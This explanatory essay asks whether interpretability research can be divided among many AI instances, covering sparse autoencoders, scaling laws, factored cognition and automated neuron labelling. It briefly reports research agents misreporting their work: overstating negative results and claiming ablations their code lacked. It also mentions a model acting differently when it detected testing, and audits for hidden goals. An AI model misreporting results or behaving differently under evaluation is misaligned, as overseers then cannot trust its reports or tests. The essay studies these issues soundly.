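# Dividing interpretability research among many AI instances

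## What interpretability researchers study, and the argument for dividing the work

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they have to find out afterwards what the finished weights compute. Interpretability is the research field that tries to do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines its mechanistic branch as the study of a network's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Those computations include both the weights and the values that arise while the network runs.

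Safety is much of the reason for interpretability research. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, and a model that conceals an aim may pass every test its developers think of. Barez and colleagues argue that in such cases researchers need to look at the model's internal mechanism.

Interpretability research is slow, and for several years some researchers have proposed handing it to AI systems in bulk. They argue that it splits into small, independent tasks, so thousands of instances of a model could work on it side by side. A company that has trained a model can run many instances of it at once. The instances have the same weights, but each has its own working memory, so one instance's findings don't reach the others unless something passes them on.

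### One sentence through a small model

If a small language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, is given the words *Nora Quill laughed, and Nora*, a good continuation is *Quill*. This person is unlikely to appear in the model's training data, so the surname has to come from the sentence itself.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For simplicity, each word here is one token. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, say 512 of them, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, here two. Each layer has attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, then brings over information from each in proportion to its weight. The MLP processes each position separately. It consists of neurons,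 and each neuron's activation is a single number for each token.

Each component adds its output to the list of numbers at a position instead of replacing the list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. With small simplifications, Barez and colleagues write it as

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting list, $L$ is the number of layers, $h_{k-1}$ is the total on entry to layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the total once that layer's attention heads have added their part. People on both sides of the dispute over dividing the work can appeal to this equation. The output is a plain sum, so a researcher can ask what any one component contributed. But every term in the sum is a function of the totals that earlier layers produced, so what a component in layer 2 contributes depends on what layer 1 did.

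In the Nora sentence, a head in layer 1 can put its weight, at *Quill*, on the token just before and add a record to the stream that the previous token was *Nora*. At the second *Nora*, a head in layer 2 puts its weight on whichever earlier position carries a record that matches the current token. That position is *Quill*, so the head copies *Quill* into the prediction. Researchers call the layer-2 head an induction head, and they have found the same arrangement in many language models.

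### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A researcher who knows which components took part still has to work out what their activations represent. The obvious place to look is in single neurons. The researcher could label a neuron "colour" if it were active only on colour words and if forcing it on pushed the model towards them. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The neuron that is active on *laughed* might also be active on postcodes and closing brackets.

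Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction across many neurons. For example, the model might represent "this token is a surname" as a characteristic pattern over all 512 numbers at *Quill*, without having a surname neuron. Barez and colleagues also ask for causal evidence that strengthening or suppressing the pattern changes what the model does with surnames.

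The usual explanation for the mismatch between neurons and features is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, the activations of two neurons can be plotted as a point, with one axis for each neuron, and three features can be represented as arrows from the origin, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the point's direction identifies it, although each neuron takes part in at least two of the features. If two features are present, the point falls between their arrows, which makes them harder to identify. Hundreds of neurons allow a great many directions nearly at right angles to one another, so features interfere with each other only slightly. Barez and colleagues still call superposition a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks where features do not outnumber neurons.

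The standard tool for pulling overlapping features apart is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. It takes the list of activations $h$ and produces a longer list $z$, with one number for each dictionary entry. From $z$ it has to rebuild $h$ as $Dz$, where each column of $D$ holds the direction that belongs to one entry. Training minimises

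$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term penalises a bad reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises the use of many entries at once by adding up the sizes of the numbers in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. With 512 activations and sixteen entries for each, the dictionary has 8,192 entries. A few dozen might be active on *Quill*, and one of those might stand for surnames. Training gives each entry a number but no description, so a person or an AI has to work out what it stands for. For large models, researchers have extracted dictionaries with millions of entries.

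### Circuits, ablation and audits

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as the two heads in the Nora sentence. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching a component off, or replacing its output, and seeing what changes. If they replace the layer-1 head's output with its average over other texts, the probability of *Quill* should drop sharply. That would show that the head matters for this sentence, but the circuit could still be incomplete, because an analysis can find one causal path and miss others that serve the same behaviour, as Barez and colleagues warn.

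An audit is a search for undesirable behaviour or hidden aims in a trained model, and it usually doesn't start from a particular component. The survey describes a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which researchers further trained a model to have a hidden goal. Teams that did not know the goal then tried to discover it, each with different techniques.

### The argument in four premises

The proposal's unit of work, the piece given to one copy, could be a dictionary entry to label, a circuit component to explain, or a behaviour to audit. Thousands of copies can share such work only if four conditions hold, and proponents seldom set these out together.

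1. Listing: the work consists of units that someone can list in advance.
2. Independence: a copy can finish each unit correctly without the results of the others.
3. Checking: someone can check each result cheaply.
4. Adding up: the results together give the understanding that people want.

If all four hold, output grows with the number of copies. The remaining questions are how much the copies cost and how much of the work is serial, meaning steps that must be done in sequence however many copies are available.

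The small model's dictionary makes the premises concrete. Its 8,192 entries are the list. Independence holds if a copy can label entry 4,017 without the label of entry 4,018. Checking holds if, say, another copy can use the label to predict which texts activate the entry, and a program can compare the prediction with the record. The premise that the results add up is harder to satisfy. Copies working alone could label all 8,192 entries correctly, and a reader of the finished catalogue might still not learn how the model gets from *Nora* to *Quill*.

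Whether a partial catalogue of a model's parts is enough depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which looks for whatever helps on a practical safety task, from ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete account of how a model computes. Their pragmatic example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model by the AI company Anthropic that behaved differently when it saw signs that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations, used it to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, and could then observe its ordinary behaviour. They did not need the full mechanism. A partial catalogue may be enough for tasks like this, but someone who wants to rule out every hidden failure needs parts that together account for the model's whole computation.

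### Who has made the argument

A 2023 demonstration by OpenAI brought the idea to a wide audience. OpenAI ran one procedure on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model than GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron's behaviour and then helped to score it. Most of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI nevertheless presented the method as part of a plan to automate alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because it expected better models to write better explanations. The case for using many copies of a model also depends on having many separate tasks to give them. The procedure met this need almost incidentally, because a network's neurons are a ready-made list and each one went through the steps alone.

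OpenAI's method assumed that the work could be listed as separate pieces, allowed each piece to be done independently, and included an explicit check on the results. The team eventually wanted to explain whole circuits, but acknowledged that its method did not. For example, a neuron that is active on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences, and a description based only on the input text cannot distinguish between the two.

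Jan Leike, one of the people behind that work, made the general case later the same year in Daniel Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). At the time, Leike co-led an OpenAI team that hoped to solve the alignment of AI systems far smarter than people within four years, by first building an automated researcher of roughly human ability. He said AI researchers scale better than human ones because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the chips on which models run. He expected to give them small, well-scoped tasks, such as writing the code for experiments, looking at results and suggesting a next step. Some "general recipe" would then combine the finished pieces. With 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks automated, he expected ten, a hundred or a thousand times as much research output.

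Leike's tasks are independent by design, so the recipe alone has to make their results add up, and he did not describe it in detail. Filan pressed him on this, arguing that a researcher surely needs the whole project in view to look at results and decide what to do next. Leike replied that the prompt can carry the broader goals and that a person can judge whether a suggested direction looks good. That is reasonable, but it means combining the results still depends on human judgement. Leike also acknowledged that nobody could check everything if the automated work equalled that of millions of people. He hoped that AI systems would help people evaluate it, an approach known as scalable oversight. He was less optimistic about listing the tasks than his slogan suggests. He divided alignment work into ordinary machine-learning engineering and large open questions about what to try at all, and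 he put progress in interpretability among the open questions.

Some people who discussed the plan online raised the same point, asking how far the alignment problem breaks down into repeatable subtasks. If it does, the remaining work is an enormous amount of labour, perhaps millions of hours, that extends what people already know how to do. If nobody knows what a solution would look like, setting AI systems loose and hoping to recognise one when it appears is a much more worrying plan. Participants used automated interpretability as the model of the easy case, but nobody argued that interpretability as a whole, beyond the labelling, is also such a case.

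Meanwhile, engineers had begun to build this division of work into their tools. In 2024 Anthropic described how it gathers example texts for millions of features. It had once used a single job, but now splits both the features and a dataset of 100 million tokens among many jobs. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Each worker, here an ordinary computing process, finds the texts on which its subset of the features is most active, and a language model can then write the descriptions. At the end, the workers' databases merge into one.

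These systems show that the tasks of gathering evidence about features can be listed and done independently. They show much less about whether the findings add up. The argument needs a merge step that joins separate findings into one account of the network, but the merge in *CLT-Forge* only files each record by layer and feature number.

Other builders have moved from one-shot labels to agents, which are AI systems that plan steps, use tools and revise their work over many turns. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* introduced one called MAIA. Tamar Rott Shaham, one of its builders, described the goal as an AI researcher that runs interpretability experiments autonomously. With an agent, each unit of work becomes a longer sequence of steps, but separate units can still run in parallel. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines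 an agent that analyses each component of a circuit independently, and compares the results with human explanations from six earlier analyses.

*You and Your Research Agent* (2025), from the interpretability tools company Goodfire, states most plainly that research questions "don't depend on one another as tightly as engineering tasks". Programmers who all implement the same feature get in one another's way, but when several agents work on one open question, they either try different approaches, only one of which needs to succeed, or replicate one another's answer. On this view, even a backlog of unreviewed experiments does limited harm, because people can work on related questions in the meantime.

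Goodfire's experience gives less support to the other premises. Its post concedes that no checklist can capture the most ambitious research questions, which counts against the premise that the work can be listed. Goodfire also reports that agents described negative results too favorably or mistook bugs for breakthroughs, and that human verification is the main bottleneck. Even parallel runs can depend on earlier work. Goodfire found that one of the most common uses for them is a batch of follow-ups to a successful first experiment, which cannot start until that experiment has finished.

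*Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) calls the field "a dream problem" for research agents because nearly every experiment runs on a computer and ablation can test the resulting claims. However, Tan has seen agents report ablation studies that their code does not contain, and he thinks the bottleneck has shifted from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. His group is building another agent to do the reviewing, but he says nobody yet knows how to evaluate it.

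*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a forum essay, takes the checking premise furthest. It predicts that AI will take over interpretability research relatively early because a program can score new methods. The program would measure whether a method helps a separate agent solve unseen tasks about a model's behaviour faster or more accurately, using tasks whose answers are hard to predict but easy to confirm. This approach does not require a list of features or any division of labour. The essay mentions independence only in a remark on forecasting, where it says that if researchers could have done parts of a project in parallel, only the longest serial subtask should count towards the project's length. It gives automated research a 5 per cent chance of producing a full decompilation of a network and a 35 per cent chance of producing a decomposition that recovers much of the network's performance.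 It gives a further 25 per cent to a collection of task-specific devices without "systematic insight" that human researchers could build on. On those odds, there is a fair chance that automated research will pass its checks but leave people understanding little more than before.

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that investigates one dictionary entry at a time, but it only did about as well as a one-shot labeller. They suspect that the scoring method, which rewarded simple descriptions over careful ones, measured the wrong thing. They also suspect that some entries have no clean description for any copy to find, in which case the list itself contains bad units.

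These statements explicitly defend independence and checking. Listing usually follows from the choice of neurons or features, and adding up gets the least argument. The field's record offers limited help with that last condition. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, where it is easiest to mistake an account of the parts for an account of the whole.

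### The objection

Critics of the proposal dispute both independence and adding up. Fazl Barez, the survey's first author, argues in a January 2026 research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, that a flat list of concepts loses the relations between them, as when one concept feeds another, which joins with a third to produce a behaviour. Some mechanisms are compositional, meaning that they work only in combination. A copy that studied only the layer-1 head in the Nora sentence would correctly report that the head records the previous token, but would have no reason to mention the completion of names. A cross-layer mechanism is a computation or representation spread over several successive layers. A model might build up its refusal of a harmful request a little in each layer, so copies that each studied one layer would see only a faint signal, and none would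 call it refusal. An emergent mechanism is a pattern in the whole network that is not visible in any part studied alone. Some networks keep giving the right answer after researchers ablate a component because other components compensate, which interpretability researchers call the hydra effect. A copy that ablated only the original component would conclude that it did nothing, and another copy that ablated only the stand-in could conclude the same about the stand-in.

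## When tasks are independent, and how much faster more copies make the work

Suppose someone lists a job's tasks and prepares one briefing, containing the model, the data and the instructions, before any copy starts. The tasks are independent if each copy can produce the correct result for its task from the briefing alone, and if someone can confirm each result without looking at the others. The copies can then finish in any order, and a copy that fails affects only its own result.

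A job can be split into tiny tasks that still depend on each other. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a paper on when teams of language models help, cites a system that completed a million-step task with no errors by treating every step as a separate subtask. Each step needed the state left by the previous one, so the steps had to run in order, however many copies were available.

### Three kinds of dependence

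The simplest kind is input dependence, where a task needs another task's output before it can start. In the small model from the Nora example, no copy can label dictionary entry 4,017 until the sparse autoencoder has finished training, because the entry doesn't exist until then.

When the meaning of one task's result depends on another's, a copy can finish its task correctly and still report something misleading. Suppose one neuron adds two points to the model's score for the surname *Quill* and another neuron in the same layer subtracts two. A copy that ablates the first neuron sees the score fall and correctly reports that the neuron promotes *Quill*. But the two neurons together have no net effect on the prediction, and a reader needs both reports to know that.

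Results need joint checking when no test can confirm one of them alone. Suppose one copy proposes the layer-1 head as part of the name-completing circuit, and another proposes the layer-2 head. A natural test is to ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and see whether the model still predicts *Quill*. Each head fails this test alone because the layer-2 head needs the record that the layer-1 head writes, so only the two proposals together can pass.

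Input dependence mostly slows the work, since some copies have to wait. The other two kinds are harder to notice, because every copy can finish on schedule and the problems appear only when someone tries to combine the results. The standard formulas account only for waiting, so they give the best-case speedup.

### A fixed job and a growing one

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up for a job of fixed size. Suppose one copy would need one unit of time for the whole job, and that copies can share a fraction $p$ of the work. With $N$ copies the shared part takes $p/N$ and the serial part still takes $1-p$, so the speed-up is

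$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

If 95 per cent of the work can be divided, 1,000 copies take 0.05 + 0.00095 of the time one copy would take, so they finish about 20 times faster. With 99 per cent, they finish about 91 times faster.

| Divisible share of the work | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
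| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If 95 per cent of the work can be divided among copies, going from 100 copies to 1,000 uses ten times as much computing power at any moment and saves about a seventh of the time. Jan Leike forecasts a hundredfold or thousandfold gain in output. Under Amdahl's law, those are the maximum gains if AI does 99 or 99.9 per cent of the work, respectively, and people do the rest at their old speed. Reaching them takes far more than a thousand copies.

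Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had twenty programming subtasks, of which eighteen were independent in one version, ten formed a chain in another, and sixteen depended on one another in a third. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance so that the agents did not have to negotiate, and timed the whole job. As the law implies, adding agents helped most when the subtasks were mostly independent and barely helped when they were heavily dependent. Even on the mostly independent version, teams fell significantly short of Amdahl's bound, which is a speedup of about 3.6 for five agents. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that did not fall significantly below the bound. When the agents had to choose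 their own subtasks, conflicts over shared work and communication overhead slowed them further.

Adding agents can reduce performance, which Amdahl's law does not capture because its predicted speedup never falls as the number of agents $N$ grows. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* tested groups of 4 to 128 agents on one synthetic task. Performance peaked at 16 agents and then declined, though the researchers warn that this peak is specific to their task, model and way of communicating. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* likewise found large gains on parallelizable tasks but diminishing returns, or even losses, on more sequential ones. *SquidAgent* (2026) accounts for this by running subtasks in parallel only when it estimates that doing so will cost strictly less than running them in sequence.

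All of this concerns a job that stays the same size. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. Suppose $N$ copies work for an hour and spend a fraction $p$ of that hour on divisible work. One copy would need $1-p$ hours for the serial part and $pN$ hours for the rest, so

$$S = (1-p) + pN$$

With $p$ at 95 per cent and 1,000 copies, Gustafson's formula gives a speed-up of about 950. This doesn't contradict Amdahl's formula, because $p$ is a share of the time one copy would take in Amdahl's formula and a share of the time the whole team takes in Gustafson's.

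Gustafson's law fits a catalogue of neurons. Suppose preparing the prompts and the scoring program takes ten hours, and one copy needs a minute per neuron. For the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, one copy would need 5,130 hours and 1,000 copies about 15, a speed-up of roughly 340. For a dictionary of ten million entries, the speed-up rises to about 940 if preparation still takes ten hours. That assumption is optimistic, because a bigger dictionary also takes longer to train.

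Amdahl's law applies to work on one fixed question about a model, such as whether it has a hidden goal and what that goal is. An investigator notices something odd, guesses at a cause, designs a test and revises the guess, and each step depends on the one before. If those steps take five hours out of a hundred, no number of copies will answer the question in under five hours. The spare copies could usefully investigate other models in the meantime, but that wouldn't speed up the first answer. Inventing a new interpretability method, which by one estimate takes 40 to 1,000 hours of connected work, is limited in the same way.

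### Duplicated effort

Both laws assume that no work is repeated. Copies that choose their own approach to an open question will often overlap. If ten copies each pick one of ten plausible approaches at random, they will try only about six and a half of them on average, and the rest of the effort is repetition.

Economists who model research call this the "stepping on toes" effect and describe it with an exponent, usually written $\lambda$. $N$ researchers working at once count as $N^\lambda$ researchers whose work does not overlap. If $\lambda$ is 1, no work overlaps. If it is 3/4, 1,000 copies count as about 178, and doubling their number adds 68 per cent to their output instead of 100.

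*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) places the exponent in a formula for technological progress:

$$\frac{\dot{A}_t}{A_t} = \alpha S_t^{\lambda} A_t^{-\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the growth rate of technology, $A_t$ is its current level, $S_t$ is the number of researchers, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta$ describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The work takes its assumed value of 3/4 for $\lambda$ from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It notes that this value is hard to estimate for the economy as a whole. When more researchers each make less progress, they may be duplicating one another's work or running out of easy ideas, and the historical data don't easily distinguish the two.

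Published estimates of the exponent are much lower than 3/4 on average. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled them and found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, notes that such a result can be read as evidence that research effort is hard to parallelize. At 0.2, a thousand researchers would count as four. That is hard to believe of any working laboratory, and the pooled studies measured research effort in quite different ways. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that counted labour and lower ones in studies that used population. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes the same exponent in a model of AI systems improving AI software, but rates diminishing returns to parallel labour as less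 important than the model's other main parameters.

None of these figures applies directly to interpretability. When copies label a catalogue, each gets different numbered entries, so $\lambda$ for the labelling itself should be close to 1. For an open question, a $\lambda$ well below 1 is a more reasonable guess, because nobody can assign all the approaches in advance without knowing what they are.

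Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks that even the exponent is too optimistic, because as long as $\lambda$ is above zero, enough researchers can make progress as fast as anyone likes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. It cannot do so within ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because somebody has to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. He proposes that effective research effort is instead capped at the amount that current tools can divide, coordinate and recombine, even if the raw effort is greater.

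He gives two reasons for the ceiling in AI research. First, experiments have serial depth. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once without shortening any of them. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. Serial depth limits interpretability less than much of AI research, because an ablation on a finished model is quick, though training a large dictionary is not.

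Trammell expects copies of an AI system to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same weights and context and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He thinks this could bring a large but limited one-time gain, so if the number of copies keeps growing quickly, progress may eventually depend on how fast the tools for dividing and combining their work improve. He writes that the question of how fast better tools can raise this limit "has barely been studied". He suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The same design would also work for an interpretability question with a known answer.

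### Factored cognition

Long before anyone could run thousands of capable AI agents, some alignment researchers were asking whether hard thinking could be split into small tasks. The factored cognition hypothesis is that it can, and that workers who each see little of the context could together solve problems none of them could solve alone. If this holds generally, a lack of shared context is not a major obstacle to dividing interpretability work.

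Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested part of the hypothesis with people and film reviews. An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small argument tree, supporting the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Judges then rated single steps without seeing the others, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed.

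Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With the full trees, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent. Rejecting every claim would have been 51 per cent accurate. Ought chose the rules for turning judgements into verdicts after seeing the data, and other reasonable rules gave accuracies of 55 to 67 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The results do not show whether trees with subclaims worked better than simpler ones that supported the claim only with quotations.

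The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which looks like decent evidence in isolation. But the reviewer meant immature adults, and mentions elsewhere in the review that one of them is a college graduate. This is dependence of meaning, because each judge could assess the quotation correctly as it stood and still help to accept a false claim. The experts found such claims hard to rebut because no short quotation contained the correction, which was spread through the review.

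True claims failed for a similar reason. In one review, a paragraph lists the small humiliations of the main character's day. No single sentence is much evidence of whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable. Of the twelve true claims the procedure wrongly rejected under one setting of the rules, six involved evidence that was indirect or ambiguous in this way. Of the nine false claims it wrongly accepted, eight got through partly because judges didn't notice that some necessary evidence was missing, which is hard to spot for someone who sees only one step.

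Ought thought that larger trees and better instructions would help, but had not tried either. The experiment was also easier than full factored cognition, because the experts who divided the argument had read the whole text. It tested whether context-limited workers can check an argument that someone else has already split well.

Another experiment, in which people worked on math problems in a relay, was even less informative. The groups struggled, and one of the people involved commented on *Solving math problems by relay* that it was unclear whether the problems, the teams or the software were at fault, and saw little to conclude about the larger question. Because people in a relay take turns, success would have shown that workers can do without much context, but not that they can work at the same time.

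Stronger evidence that the choice of split matters has since come from work on language models. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites a comparison in which a decomposition designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a lot of context. Six frameworks that automatically divide work among agents failed on the same task. Almost everywhere else in the comparison, they also did worse than asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, often at more than ten times the cost.

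### A research programme that does divide

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, describes one of ARC's lines of work as "extremely parallelizable". The work aims to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, without running it on a sample of inputs. A model that misbehaves once in a billion cases could behave well on any sample of realistic size, so an estimate from the weights might reveal a danger that testing would miss.

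ARC's method for a simple network with random inputs starts with summary statistics of those inputs, such as their average and spread, and calculates the corresponding statistics layer by layer. ARC reports that, on average over random weights, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy. ARC's researchers conjecture that such an estimator exists for every type of network.

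The conjecture splits into separate problems, one for each type of network or other computation. ARC can therefore ask one academic to extend the method to transformers, the design behind most language models, and another to look at an abstract model of computation or a system from physics. Each specialist already understands their own case, so the briefing can be short. They all test whether the new estimator does at least as well as sampling, and nobody has to wait for anyone else's answer. The problems are not fully independent, though, because ARC says it still learns important lessons from each new case, and those lessons presumably help with the next one.

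The merge step can be as simple as addition, as it would be for an estimate that ARC uses as an example. The question is whether the numbers below $2^{30}$ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of them and −1 if odd, and the method estimates the average score. The estimate starts at zero, on the presumption that the two cases are about equally common and that one number's score doesn't help predict another's. Each score worked out then changes the estimate by that score divided by $2^{30}$. A thousand copies could divide up the numbers and add their results together. If the scores were related after all, the combined estimate could be badly off even if every copy did its arithmetic correctly.

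The parallel work is only one part of ARC's plan. Researchers also need to recognise structure that training adds to a network and feed it into the estimators, and the ARC researcher says that they do not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that type. Handling realistic data currently requires too much background to give to outsiders, although the researcher thinks that suitable pieces could be separated out with some work. In both cases, someone has to be able to state a problem completely before a worker without the rest of the context can take it on.

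The same researcher rejects dividing a network into single neurons, the most obvious approach. Checking each neuron separately could make a deceptive model look honest, because no single neuron can be deceptive and deception depends on how components interact. A safe division needs pieces that are simple and cannot combine to produce a bad outcome. Neurons meet only the first condition, because each neuron's behaviour is simple given its input activations but correlated with the behaviour of other neurons.

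## Labelling neurons and features one at a time

Labelling has a more modest aim than ARC's method. A copy takes one neuron or dictionary entry and writes a short description of when it is active or how it affects the model's output. Nobody expects one such description to show that a model is safe. Researchers have divided this work among copies on a very large scale, and most use a version of the procedure that OpenAI ran on GPT-2 in 2023.

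### The labelling loop

The loop starts with one step shared by all neurons. A program runs the model over a large body of text, records how active each neuron is on each token, and pulls out the passages on which each neuron was most active. After that, each neuron can be labelled independently. The same steps apply to dictionary entries.

A language model, called the explainer, reads passages marked with one neuron's activations and proposes a description, such as "surnames". In the next step, called simulation, a language model receives the description and some passages without their activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. A program then compares the predictions with the recorded activations.

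The comparison is a Pearson correlation. If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their averages, the score is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 means that they don't track them. Suppose the surname entry in the Nora example has activations of 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0 on the words *Nora Quill laughed and Nora*. From the description "surnames", a simulator might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, which scores 1 because correlation ignores scale. From "people's names", it might predict 10, 10, 0, 0 and 10, which scores 0.41. The vaguer label isn't false, but it leads the simulator to predict activity on two words where there is none.

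A real test uses many passages, and the choice of passages affects the score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice, which mixes the passages that activate a neuron most with others picked at random. A purely random sample would contain few strong activations, so a steady score would take hundreds of passages per neuron, and simulation takes a lot of compute. The mixture needs fewer passages but biases the score towards the strongest activations.

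The choice of passages shown to the explainer also affects its labels. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, its descriptions were often concise and specific but missed much of the feature's weaker activity. When they sampled equally from each tenth of the activation range, some descriptions became too broad to be useful. Two copies shown different passages could therefore label the same feature differently, and each label would fit the passages that copy had seen.

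### Cheaper scores

A sparse autoencoder feature is inactive almost all the time. Paulo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 0.01 per cent of the passages that matter for judging a feature activate it. They argue that a label should above all distinguish passages that activate the feature from those that don't, so most of their scoring methods use a yes-or-no question instead of a prediction of activation strength.

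In detection, a language model reads the description and a whole passage, then answers whether the entry is active anywhere in the passage. The answer takes only a few tokens, so researchers can test passages where the entry is weakly active or inactive as well as those where it is strongly active. An imprecise description can still score well, because the scorer doesn't have to find the right token. "People's names" would do fairly well for the surname entry, since passages with surnames contain names, and would fail mainly on passages that contain only first names.

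Fuzzing is stricter about position. A program marks some tokens in each passage, correctly in some passages and wrongly in others, and the scorer has to identify the correctly marked passages. A scorer given the label "people's names" would wrongly accept a mark on *Nora*. But if an entry is active on the word *bank* only in texts about rivers, the label "the word *bank*" can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, which is why Paulo and colleagues recommend comparing the two.

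Two further scores need no answers from a chat model. The surprisal score measures how much a description helps a language model predict the active passages, compared with an uninformative description. The embedding score, the fastest of all the scores, uses a small model to turn the description and the passages into lists of numbers, then checks whether the active passages are closer to the description than the silent ones. Surprisal agrees least with the other scores, and the team thinks its version could be improved.

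All of these scores depend on the mix of passages in the test. Suppose a scorer using a certain label correctly classifies 95 per cent of active passages and 95 per cent of silent ones. That looks excellent on an even mix, but if the entry is active in only one passage in 10,000, the scorer will flag about 500 silent passages for each active one it finds. The label would then be close to useless as an alarm.

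Intervention scoring looks at the model's output instead of its input. Paulo and colleagues found an entry in Google's Gemma 2 9B model that pushes the model towards words about reputation, though no simple description covers the texts that activate it. Its detection score was only 0.6. To score an entry of this kind, they have the model continue a prompt $x$ twice, once normally and once while they alter the entry's activation. A scorer then estimates how likely the description $z$ is, given each continuation:

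$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

Here $i$ is a continuation with the alteration, $g$ is a normal one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The score is high if "words about reputation" becomes a much more plausible description once the scorer has read the altered text. A strong enough push can make a model repeat a single word forever, and such text is very easy to describe, so scores are comparable only between pushes of equal strength. The researchers measure strength by how far the push shifts the model's next-token predictions.

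This score partly solves the problem OpenAI acknowledged with its full-stop neuron, because increasing such a neuron's activation might show whether its role is to predict a capital letter or to count sentences.

The labels used with the cheaper scores are also very cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that an openly available model can describe a million entries for $200. The model reads 40 examples for each entry, but each example is only 32 tokens long, so the researchers expect poor labels for entries that depend on longer stretches of text.

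Some dictionary entries get no label because the text sample never activates them. In an autoencoder dictionary for Gemma with about 131,000 entries per layer, a sample of ten million tokens left 15 per cent of the entries inactive on average, and 30 per cent were active no more than 200 times. With a sample closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1 per cent stayed inactive. An instance assigned an inactive entry has no examples to base a label on. Adding more instances would not help, since they would all read the same sample.

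### The 2023 run, and how it divides

OpenAI studied GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, and reported that over 1,000 of its 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The score is a correlation, and its square is the share of variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, so 0.8 corresponds to 64 per cent. Most of the neurons that scored this high were not very interesting, and GPT-4 could not explain some interesting neurons. The method also worked worse on larger models, perhaps because their later layers are harder to describe.

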